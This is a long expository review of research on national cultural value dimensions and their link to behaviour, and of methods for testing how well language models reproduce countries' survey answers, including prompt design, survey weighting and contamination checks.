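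One of the ten items on Inglehart and Welzel's map asks whether most people can be trusted. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) examined 51 countries and found that respondents in countries such as China had a narrower circle of people in mind than respondents in rich Western countries. Correcting for this changed how countries ranked on trust.

Welzel and Inglehart make a good case that weak correlations inside a country do not prove that its average is biased. But neither a large sample nor a strong correlation with outside facts can show that the average is unbiased. A forecast of people's answers to a fixed questionnaire can be right even if they understand the questions differently, since it is scored against those same answers. However, a claim that one population trusts more than another needs evidence that both meant the same thing by their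 answers.

### How well values predict behaviour at work

Most research on Hofstede's dimensions concerns work. *Examining the Impact of Culture's Consequences* (Taras, Kirkman and Steel, 2010) combined 598 studies with more than 200,000 people to measure how strongly the four original dimensions relate to outcomes such as job performance and commitment to the employer. Among individuals, the average effect size was 0.18 and was similar for all four dimensions. Read as a correlation, 0.18 means values account for about 3 percent of the variance in the outcomes.

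Values were most strongly related to emotions, followed by attitudes, then behaviour, and least to job performance. Personality and demographic traits predicted performance, absence and leaving the job better than values did, but values better predicted commitment and feelings about working in a team. Values also had stronger effects in countries with strict social norms.

The effect of 0.18 among individuals comes from research that measured each person's own values. It does not show how well a worker's behaviour could be predicted from their country's Hofstede score, which is the same for everyone in that country.

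Field, Bosco and colleagues (2021), in *More alike than different?*, asked whether the relation between two variables changes with culture, for example whether dissatisfied employees are more likely to want to leave in some countries than in others. They examined 136 relations in about 50,000 published findings. After they corrected for statistical artifacts, cultural models explained about 5 to 7 percent of the variance in the findings. Most of the variation between the 136 relations came from sampling error.

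One of the six models in their comparison was the United Nations' division of the world into regions, which contains no information about values. It explained about as much as the dimensions of Hofstede or Schwartz. For these relations, then, knowing a country's value scores has little advantage over knowing its region. This is compatible with a review of organisational culture, *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture*, in which country explained only a minor part of the differences between organisations, and national culture explained less than half of that part.

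### Moral dilemmas in 130 countries

A much larger data set on the choices of populations comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The groups varied in nine respects, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Because the website combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a group's probability of being spared.

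"The Moral Machine experiment" estimated preferences separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one contained countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contained most of Latin America together with France and some territories under French influence. People nearly everywhere preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

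Participants from countries that scored higher on individualism had a stronger preference for saving the larger number and for saving the young. Participants from richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status.

These answers come from a game that participants chose to play. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, so the results describe similar internet users in each country better than its population as a whole. Among the nearly half a million participants who gave information about themselves, traits such as age, income, politics and religion had no sizeable effect on the preferences, so these traits predicted little of the disagreement between individuals.

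### Votes in the Eurovision Song Contest

The Eurovision Song Contest records real choices. Each country gives 12, 10 and then 8 to 1 points to its ten favourite songs from other countries. Since the late 1990s, viewers' votes have decided these points, alone or together with a jury. A good song gets points from many countries, so researchers first have to separate a song's general appeal from one country's liking for another.

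García and Tanase (2013), in *Measuring Cultural Dynamics Through the Eurovision Song Contest*, did this with a simple index:

bias = p / 12 − (s − p) / (12 × (N − 2))

Here *p* is the number of points one country gives another, *s* is the total the receiving country gets, and *N* is the number of voting countries. If a country gives 12 points to a song that collects 132 from 42 voting countries, the index is 1 − 120/480, or 0.75. The index is zero when the country gives exactly as many points as the others did on average.

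They averaged this index over the contests from 1975 to 2012 and compared it with the distance between the countries' values, which they calculated by adding the differences on Hofstede's four original dimensions and dividing by 100. The correlation was −0.441 (95 percent confidence interval −0.545 to −0.324). Countries with similar values gave each other more points than expected from the songs alone, and the distance in values accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the index.

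The interval is too narrow because it treats 206 pairs of countries as independent observations. The pairs come from only 17 countries, and each country can appear in up to 32 of them, once as voter and once as recipient with every other country. A fairer test would be to shuffle the Hofstede scores among the 17 countries many times and count how often a correlation this large arises by chance.

The value distance between two countries is the same in both directions, but the votes they give each other often differ. Turkey gave Armenia more points than other countries did, while Armenia mostly gave Turkey fewer than other countries did. García and Tanase suggest that Armenians living in Turkey could explain Turkey's votes, and that historical conflict could explain Armenia's.

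*The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?* (Ginsburgh and Noury, 2008) studied the contests from 1975 to 2003. According to the summary in *It is not just about the Melody* (Svete and Hostnik, 2020), the quality of the music influenced the points most. Countries formed groups that favoured each other, but linguistic and cultural similarity explained these groups better than politics did.

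Studies that include geography in the model leave less of the voting for values to explain. Blangiardo and Baio (2014), in *Evidence of bias in the Eurovision song contest*, analysed the votes of 48 countries between 1998 and 2012. They estimated that the odds of a country giving a song more than any particular number of points were about 3.4 times as high if the song came from a neighbouring country (a log-odds effect of 1.21). Migration from the performing to the voting country also had a positive effect. They found some favouritism, such as German votes for Turkey, but no clear case of one country systematically marking another down.

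Their model also has a cultural component, which sorts the voting countries into four clusters by their votes rather than by value scores. The clusters include recognisable groups such as the former Yugoslavia. Because the clusters are made from votes, they can describe a voting pattern, but they are not independent evidence that culture caused it.

D'Angelo, Murphy and Alfò (2018), in *Latent Space Modeling of Multidimensional Networks*, tested whether distance, a shared border, a shared official language, a shared widely spoken language or a common history explained voting in the Eurovision contests from 1998 to 2015. Only a shared border mattered, and it explained little of the overall pattern. Their model also placed countries that often exchanged votes close together on an abstract map. Only about 11 percent of a country's land neighbours were among its closest countries on that map.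 Spain was closer to Romania than to Portugal or France, possibly because many Romanians live in Spain.

The finding on language contradicts Ginsburgh and Noury's. The studies cover different years and separate song quality from national bias in different ways, so it is unclear from the votes whether language matters.

### Popular videos on YouTube

In *Cultural values and cross-cultural video consumption on YouTube*, Park, Park and colleagues (2017) recorded the 50 most popular YouTube videos each day in each of 74 countries between November 2014 and April 2015. They linked countries whose lists had videos in common, giving more weight to a video that was popular in only two countries than to one that was popular everywhere. They measured how close each country was to all the others in this network and examined what predicted that closeness in the 58 countries with Hofstede scores.

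National wealth, internet use and the international reach of a country's language together explained 24 percent of the differences in closeness, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Hofstede's four dimensions explained 41 percent, and all seven predictors explained 48 percent. Countries shared more videos with the rest of the world if they scored high on individualism, power distance and masculinity and low on uncertainty avoidance. A second measure captured whether a country linked others that had little in common. The four dimensions explained 21 percent of the differences on this measure, and the other three factors explained 6 percent.

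This evidence supports the dimensions more strongly than the Eurovision votes do, because the researchers compared the dimensions with competing explanations. But it shows only how much a country's viewing overlaps with that of other countries, not which videos people will watch. The researchers also warn of the ecological fallacy, which is to infer what individuals are like from data about groups. A country with several immigrant communities that each watch only videos from their country of origin would look open to the world even if none of its inhabitants were. When the researchers added a measure of international migration to the analysis, individualism was no longer a significant predictor.

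### From correlation to explanation

A correlation between countries rests on few cases, however many people took part in the surveys behind it. The smallest correlation that is significant at the 5 percent level is:

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where *n* is the number of countries and *t* is the critical value of the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, about 2.05 for 30 countries.

| Number of independent countries | Smallest significant correlation |
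|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.36 |
| 58 | 0.26 |
| 130 | 0.17 |

With 30 countries, a correlation of 0.40 is statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.66, so the true relation could be close to zero or very strong. If a researcher compares six dimensions with ten kinds of behaviour and none of the 60 relations is real, about three correlations will still be significant by chance.

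These thresholds assume that countries are independent of each other, but neighbouring countries are not. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar values and habits partly because they share a history, have related languages and have had much migration between them. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. If 30 countries contain only as much independent information as 15, the threshold rises from 0.36 to 0.51. Researchers can account for this by comparing countries only within the same region, or by using a statistical model in which nearby countries have correlated errors.

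Wealth is the most common rival explanation. Hofstede found correlations between his dimensions and national wealth, and the Chinese questionnaire later added a correlation with economic growth. Steel and Taras conclude that wealth and freedom may shape national values. Suppose individualism correlates at 0.7 with national income, and some behaviour correlates at 0.6 with national income because it costs money. Income alone would then produce a correlation of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6) between individualism and the behaviour, even if values had no influence on the behaviour. With 30 countries, that correlation would be statistically significant.

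Adding wealth to the analysis helps, but does not always give a clear answer. If wealth makes people more individualistic and individualism changes what they watch, removing the effect of wealth would also remove part of the effect of values. In Park and colleagues' YouTube data, the reach of a country's language predicted closeness, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers added the value dimensions. They take this to mean that values are the stronger influence. But English-speaking countries are also among the most individualistic, and 58 countries are too few to show with confidence which of two overlapping predictors matters.

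Testing whether the dimensions help with prediction is easier than testing whether they are causes. A researcher can fit one model with income, region and language and another that adds the value scores, then compare their errors on countries held out from both. Whole regions should be held out together, because otherwise a model can predict Norway's choices from Sweden's. None of the correlations reported above comes from such a test. Svete and Hostnik tried to forecast Eurovision results from past voting patterns and information about countries and songs, but their forecasts were hardly better than the bookmakers' odds.

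## Scoring models on national value dimensions

Researchers can give a language model the questionnaires behind the national value dimensions and calculate its score on individualism or power distance as they would for a country. If the prompt names no country, the scores indicate which countries the model's default answers resemble. Researchers can also name a country in the prompt to test whether the model can reproduce that country's position relative to others.

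### From 24 answers to six scores

Many of these tests use Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which has 24 items with five answer options each. The tester puts each item to the model several times, with or without an instruction to answer as a person from a particular country, and averages the answers. Each of Hofstede's six dimension scores then combines four of these averages. For individualism, the formula is:

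individualism = 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + C

Each term is the average rating of how important that feature would be in an ideal job, from 1 for utmost importance to 5 for very little or none. Suppose a model answering as an American averages 2.4 for job security, 1.6 for personal time, 2.8 for a job that family and friends respect and 1.8 for interesting work. Its score is 35 × (2.4 − 1.6) + 35 × (2.8 − 1.8) + C, or 63 + C. A model that rated security and personal time equally would get the same score if its rating for a respected job were 1.8 higher than its rating for interesting work.

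C is the same for every country, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. But Hofstede published his scores without saying which C they include, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) concludes that a model's absolute score therefore cannot be compared with a country's. For example, the published individualism scores are 91 for the United States and 20 for China. If a model scores 30 before C is added, a C of 20 brings it to 50, which is closer to China's score, and a C of 40 brings it to 70, which is closer to that of the United States.

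*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing only the order of countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50, then added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's. Its results about which country a model is closest to depend on those constants. To keep the size of the differences, a tester can remove C by averaging the model's scores and the published scores separately across the same countries, then subtracting each average from its own set.

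Testers also need to check the scoring formulas. Masoud and colleagues give one part of the masculinity formula a weight of 25, while Luther and Brown, citing Hofstede's manual, give it 35. The 25 may be a misprint, but scores calculated with different weights are not comparable.

Some survey items are a poor fit for a language model, such as those about the respondent's health or how often they feel nervous. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to only about 76 percent of prompts and GPT-4 to about 77 percent. Replacing the missing answers with a neutral 3 would pull the scores towards the middle. When the prompt did not request a human's answer, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important because an AI has no need of it. The researchers excluded prompts of this kind from most of their analysis.

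### What the scores leave out

Dimension scores can show whether a model ranks countries in the same order as surveys do. They use only national averages, so they don't test whether the model can predict the spread of opinions within a country or any particular person's view.

A model that ignores disagreement within a country can get the averages wrong. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people rate personal time as 1 and 40 percent rate it as 3, for an average of 1.8. A model that always gives the most common answer will average 1.0, which raises the individualism score it gives the country by 28 points. Such a model will tend to exaggerate the differences between countries. This may partly explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, whose scores varied most between countries in Luther and Brown's test, came no closer to the real scores than several models whose scores varied less.

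Luther and Brown collected 50 answers per item for each combination of model and country, because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents. Fifty answers from one model to the same prompt show how much its output varies, but they are not equivalent to a sample of 50 people with different lives.

### Whether models order countries correctly

Masoud and colleagues tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the United States, China and the Arab countries. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model ranks the three in the same order as the published scores and −1 if it reverses that order. When the models answered as a person from each place, the average tau across the dimensions was −0.73 for Llama 2, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4.

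Three places are too few for a convincing test. A random order is entirely correct one time in six, and an average over six independent random orders would typically be about 0.26 away from zero, so GPT-4's result is no evidence that it did better than guessing. The paper also reports that GPT-4 ranked China correctly on two thirds of the dimensions but never ranked the United States or the Arab countries correctly. Guessing would give each place the correct rank one third of the time.

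In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten World Values Survey questions. When the prompt described only an average human being, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When it described someone born and living in a particular country, the newer models' answers usually moved closer to that country's, but for some countries they moved further away.

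*LLMs and Cultural Values* is a larger test. It covers 11 countries and their languages, and 10 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Of its 63 items, 24 are Hofstede's and 39 come from the World Values Survey. The researchers correlated the models' dimension scores with the published scores across the 11 countries. When an English prompt named the country, the average correlation was 0.78 for individualism, 0.66 for indulgence, 0.62 for power distance, 0.38 for long-term orientation, 0.37 for masculinity and 0.35 for uncertainty avoidance. A single correlation across 11 countries has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so the evidence that models can order countries is much stronger for some dimensions than for others.

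Luther and Brown found similar results for individualism and masculinity. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The models came closest to the real scores on individualism. Japan has one of the highest masculinity scores in the world, but the models gave it a low one, even when the prompt named Japan.

A model can also rank countries fairly well on one item but poorly predict a country's pattern of answers across items. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested for this by correlating the models' answers for a country with that country's real averages across 23 World Values Survey items. The correlation was 0.92 for the Netherlands, 0.87 for the United States and 0.85 for Germany, but only 0.20 for India. When models answered as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.72 with the real answers of Americans. The models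 seem to have one set of default answers, which naming a country only partly changes.

Luther and Brown found the same pattern for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. But naming a country reduced the total distance to the six countries for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell by about 24 percent, from 1,037 to 792 points. All these distances depend on constants the researchers chose.

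### Individualism in the advice models give

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) scored models on their advice rather than their questionnaire answers, because people ask chatbots for advice on problems such as family conflicts. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager, from users in ten countries. Two other language models rated each of the 840 responses from 1 for collectivist to 5 for individualist. From the ratings, he then subtracted the average answer in the user's country to a related World Values Survey item, rescaled from 1 to 5.

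On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 points for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japan result to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

These gaps are hard to interpret because a rating of 3 for a piece of advice need not mean the same degree of individualism as a rescaled survey average of 3, even though both scales run from 1 to 5. The two models that rated the advice also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575.

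Whether it is correct to treat Japan as more group-oriented than the United States also depends on the measure. Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries on the survey items that Jeripity Venkata used, which cover topics such as divorce, religion and authority. On Hofstede's individualism scale, Japan scores 46, below Germany's 67 and the United States' 91.

The dilemmas also do not test prediction, because each one ends with the question of what the user should do, and a model able to predict the majority view might still recommend something else.

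### Three assumptions behind the scores

All of these studies assume that a few answers reveal something general about a model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides this into three assumptions and tests each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. *Stability* means that the result doesn't depend on trivial features of the test. *Extrapolability* means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability*, a term Santurkar and colleagues also use, here means that prompts can reliably produce a particular culture's answers.

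To test stability, they asked the models 180 questions from the set by Durmus and colleagues, reversing the order of the answer options or requesting the text of the chosen option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester could therefore reach a different conclusion about which country a model resembles by listing "very important" last instead of first. The prompts named no country, so the test does not show whether changing the format also changes the order of countries. The order would stay the same if the answers for every country moved equally.

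Khan and colleagues also tested stability with job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's dimensions. The researchers varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, whether they had to give reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt described a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect was statistically significant for 14 of the 24 combinations of change and dimension. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.77 on long-term orientation (on a scale from −1 to 1), but its effect on power distance was only 0.015. Not all of these changes are trivial, since an applicant and a manager could reasonably prefer different letters.

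Extrapolability failed for the human scores as well as the models'. The researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, with each model covering a fifth of the countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then again using every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters agreed with the full set hardly better than chance, both for the models' scores and for the published human ones. This is a good reason not to judge a model's overall "culture" from its individualism score. But Hofstede's dimensions are separate because they order countries differently, so the result does not show that the models are incoherent.

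To test steerability, Khan and colleagues instructed the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The distance between a model's answers and a country's was on average 6.14 times the distance between two countries. When software optimised the prompt using half of the human answers, the ratio was still 1.94. They conclude that the answers of any other country in the data would be a better guide to a country's opinions than the models were.

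If the researchers represented each country by its average answers, part of this distance may come from comparing a model's single choice with an average. Suppose a country's answers divide 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options. On a scale from 0 to 1, the country's average is 0.33, but a model that correctly picks the most common option is placed at 0. That gap of 0.33 is about twice the typical difference between two countries, which is roughly 0.16 if the standard deviation across countries is 0.114. A model that knows the most common answer in every country could therefore have a ratio of 1.94. The ratio of 6.14 is too large for this explanation. Picking options at random would give a ratio between 2 and 3 by the same arithmetic, so a reversed answer scale, either in the models' answers or in the analysis, may have contributed.

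Khan and colleagues also showed that a finding can depend on whether the model is offered a neutral option. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had reported, based on forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, they also found unequal preferences. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. This does not prove that GPT-4o has no such bias, since developers may have trained it to give neutral answers when it can. But a report that gives only the forced choices omits the fact that GPT-4o chooses the neutral option when it is available.

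### Newer models and possible defences

Later studies of newer models support the warning about extrapolation. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the models' advice was 1.85 points more individualist than the survey answers on women's careers after marriage, but 0.26 points less individualist on challenging a manager. Someone who tested only the workplace question would have concluded that the models were less individualist than the survey respondents.

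Newer evidence on steerability is more favourable than Khan and colleagues' result. In Luther and Brown's test, naming a country moved most models closer to the real scores overall, and Wedgwood and colleagues found clear improvements for Jordan, Egypt and India. The failures for France and Japan show that these averages do not guarantee a good result for any one country.

There is less new evidence on stability. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, about 87 percent of answers matched the model's most common answer when the researchers repeated the same prompt with different settings. This shows that answers are consistent when the wording is identical, but not whether they stay consistent when the options are reordered. The same paper cites *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which found that larger models were fairly consistent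 across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics.

People also react to the order of options and the length of a scale, which is why Khan and colleagues chose several of their changes. They did not test the same changes on human respondents, so their results do not show that models are less stable than people. They also say that their findings do not make such tests invalid in principle. They recommend registering the design before collecting data, so that nobody can select the most striking format afterwards, and looking for changes that overturn the result. A tester can also reverse the options in half of the runs and report the scores for each order.

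### Patterns of similarity among 170 countries

*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study presented that year at ICML, a machine learning conference. The study examines how a model relates countries to one another instead of scoring each one. For each of nine domains, such as religion, currency and food, the researchers asked eight models the same question about 170 countries and recorded the probability of every possible answer. They then calculated how similar each country's probabilities were to every other country's.

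Two numbers summarise the result for each domain. The effective rank measures how many distinct patterns of answers there are, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. If all 170 countries had the same pattern, the effective rank would be low and the agreement high. The article gives an example of each combination:

| Domain | Distinct patterns | Agreement between countries |
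|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High |
| Currency | Many | Low |
| Food | Many | High, with clusters of similar countries |
| Religion | Few | Low, with separate blocs |

All eight models treated food like currency, as if neighbouring countries' cuisines had nothing in common. Larger models did not do much better, and Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) outperformed the version with 70 billion.

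This approach avoids the problem of Hofstede's unknown constants and uses whole probability distributions instead of averages. But its human benchmark is much weaker. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. Their ranking shows whether people expect religion to vary more than house numbers, but not which countries resemble each other. People also placed national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, which makes it less clear that the models were wrong about food. All the models were openly available and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger commercial models.

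The nine domains are mostly about facts and habits, but a tester could apply the same idea to values. In the World Values Survey answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States form a group of similar countries, with Japan somewhat less close, while Egypt, Iran and Turkey form a looser group. If a model captures these similarities, its answers for each country should form the same groups. This benchmark would be based on each population's own answers, unlike the ranking by 80 people.

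### When to use a dimension score

A dimension score is a useful summary for testing whether a model can order many countries on one value. The tester should report the correlation for each dimension separately and compare it with a simple baseline, such as ordering the countries by national income, which is related to individualism.

Claims about a particular topic need an item-by-item comparison, because an average can hide errors on individual items. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' answers closely matched the differences between countries on the importance of religion and on casual sex, but tended to vary in the wrong direction on the importance of politics. The models also rated homosexuality as justifiable for most countries, although people's real answers vary more between countries on that item than on any other in the study.

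The World Values Survey is the better choice for this comparison because it publishes the answers to each question. For Hofstede's questionnaire, only the final national scores are available, so a tester cannot tell which of the four items behind a score the model got wrong.

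## Preparing the survey data and putting the question to the model

A good forecast can score poorly if the tester calculated the human answers badly, and a model can fail to give its best forecast if the tester prompted it for something else. Both problems arise before scoring, so no choice of measure can fix them.

### Choosing the survey and its items

The World Values Survey covers dozens of countries, with national samples large enough to estimate a country's response distribution but too small for many subgroups. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses files with 1,528 respondents for Germany and 2,596 for the United States. The European Social Survey has the same limitation and covers only Europe. For American subgroups, a tester can use the General Social Survey, Pew's American Trends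 Panel or the much larger Cooperative Election Study, which has about 60,000 respondents. An individual-level test needs a file with each person's answers, preferably to many questions. Records of real votes have other problems, such as turnout.

Wedgwood and colleagues left out near-duplicates and questions that name a country's own parties or institutions, which are unsuitable for comparing countries. They also excluded questions about the respondent's own health or happiness, which make little sense for a model that answers as itself. A test that uses only forecasting prompts could keep these questions, since a model can predict how other people rate their health.

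Each long checklist counted as one question in the score. Three checklists, on qualities children should learn, unwelcome neighbours and the effects of immigration, have 28 entries in total. If every entry had counted separately, the three lists would have made up 22 percent of the score instead of 3 percent.

If the prompt describes the respondent, the tester also has to remove questions that nearly repeat the description. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) described groups by ideology, so they dropped questions about political leaning.

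### Weights, missing answers and small groups

To see what survey weights do, suppose 40 percent of a country's adults have a degree, but 700 of the 1,000 respondents do. If 70 percent of the graduates and 40 percent of the others agree with a statement, a simple count gives 61 percent agreement. Weighting counts each graduate as 40/70, or about 0.57, and everyone else as 60/30, or 2, which gives 52 percent. If a tester skips the weights, a model that predicts the national figure exactly will appear to be wrong by 9 percentage points.

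Unequal weights also make the figure less precise. The effective sample size is:

effective n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size in this example is 700, not 1,000, and the tester should use the lower number to calculate margins of error. In an individual-level test, each prediction has its own correct answer, so weights matter only when averaging the scores.

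A tester can leave out "don't know" answers, as Wedgwood and colleagues do, or count them as an option, but the choice changes the percentages the model should predict. In Pew's question on trade with China, 42 percent of Americans named China as the main beneficiary and 19 percent were unsure. Without the unsure respondents, China's share rises to about 52 percent. The right target is 52 percent if the prompt offers no "not sure" option and 42 percent if it does.

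Leaving out people who didn't answer can also hide how uncertain the target is. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses 47 questions from the European Social Survey and makes no adjustment for missing answers, because the median respondent answered all 47. But 14.9 percent of respondents did not place themselves on the left-right scale. If half of those who answered chose the left, the share among all respondents could be from 43 to 57 percent. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) keeps only items with less than 20 percent missing answers within each country, but a left-right question with 14.9 percent missing would still meet that limit.

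Small groups cause a different problem, sampling error. If half of a population says yes, the share in a random sample of 42 people will differ from the true share by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with less than 2 points in a sample of 500. Without a minimum group size, a model will seem to predict small minorities worse than majorities even if its forecasts for both are equally good. Fröhling and colleagues excluded items with fewer than 500 answers.

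Merging groups is another solution, but it removes differences the test may be meant to detect. Gong and colleagues divided respondents to the Cooperative Election Study into 20 groups by five levels of ideology, two genders and white or non-white, which they call a coarse reduction. They dropped non-binary respondents, who made up 0.73 percent of the sample, or roughly 440 people. That is too few to divide by race and ideology but enough for one group with a margin of error of about 5 points.

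### Dates and training data

The prompt should name the year of the survey, because opinions change. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. Fröhling and colleagues put the country and the year in their prompts. Wedgwood and colleagues did not include a year in theirs, so some of the error they measured may reflect changes in opinion since the interviews.

The safest way to prevent a model from recalling published results is to use a survey conducted after its training data ended. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) added a survey on the 2025 German election to their comparison in *Survey Response Generation* because models might have seen the results of the older American and German surveys they used. Fröhling and colleagues say their models are highly unlikely to have seen the World Values Survey data. That seems too confident, since data from the wave they used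 has been public since 2020.

Even when a survey is new, a model could do well by reproducing memorized results from the previous wave, because many opinions change slowly. The tester can check how well this would work by scoring the previous wave's figures, unchanged, as a forecast of the new ones.

If no newer survey exists, the tester can look for signs of recall. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on a survey whose results came out in early 2024. Only GPT-4o mini had training data that ended before then. The paper argues that a model that had memorised the results would give nearly exact national figures, and it checks for this with tests that include removing or changing information in the prompt. But a model could remember a figure imprecisely, so a lack of exact matches does not rule out that the results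 were in its training data.

*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) uses a more direct check for memorisation, though its task is inferring American voters' race from their names. It compares a model's accuracy on voters who registered before and after its training data ended, leaving out the month in between. Anthropic's Haiku model correctly inferred race for 82.6 percent of the earlier voters and 81.5 percent of the 675 later ones, which is little sign of memorisation. For surveys, this comparison works best with the same item in two waves, because old and new items may differ in difficulty.

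When a model is asked to predict survey answers, having seen the questions in training is a less serious problem than having seen the results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four psychological questionnaires. It found that models could recall the items and how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. This undermines tests of a model's own values or personality. But a model asked to predict Egyptians' answers gains little from recognising the question unless it has also seen how Egyptians answered.

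### Persona and forecasting prompts compared

Wedgwood and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prompt wording. They asked four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 101 questions in 13 combinations of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

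Each question came in four versions: a translation with nothing added, one that mentioned the user's country, a persona prompt and a forecasting prompt. This produced 21,008 responses. The main measure is *directional alignment*:

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer to the English question with no country, R is its answer to the version under test, and H is the distribution of human answers. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. For ordered options, it measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match, and for unordered options, only how many would have to change. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people say yes to a question. If the model says no by default and yes when the prompt names the country, the distance falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and directional alignment is the drop of 0.4. A negative value means the prompt moved the model's answer away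 from the human answers.

| Model | Translated question only | User's country | Persona prompt | Forecasting prompt | Usable answers to the forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

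The forecasting prompt did better than the persona prompt in all 13 language-country combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen. For Claude, it did better in only 7, and the two prompts did equally well on average. Translating the question without naming a country barely helped Gemini and made the other three models slightly worse.

The gains were largest on religion and science, where GPT-5.4 reached 0.187. Questions about trust and democracy were harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in institutions for India than people there reported, and it did not predict the unusually high trust in China. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi did not beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini with forecasting prompts in their own languages.

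Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 means little because Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the forecasting prompts, often by refusing in Arabic, so the two averages cover different items. Testers should compare models only on items that all of them answered, and report refusals separately.

The remaining error is also hard to interpret. The forecasting prompt reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from 0.343 to 0.270, but each response was a single option compared with a whole distribution. In the example above, even the best single answer leaves a distance of 0.3, so part of the 0.270 is unavoidable with this design.

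Every version of the prompt ended with the same instruction, which in English told an unsure model to choose the option that "best matches your view". In the forecasting prompts, this contradicted the request to predict someone else's answer, so a prompt without the contradiction might have produced better predictions.

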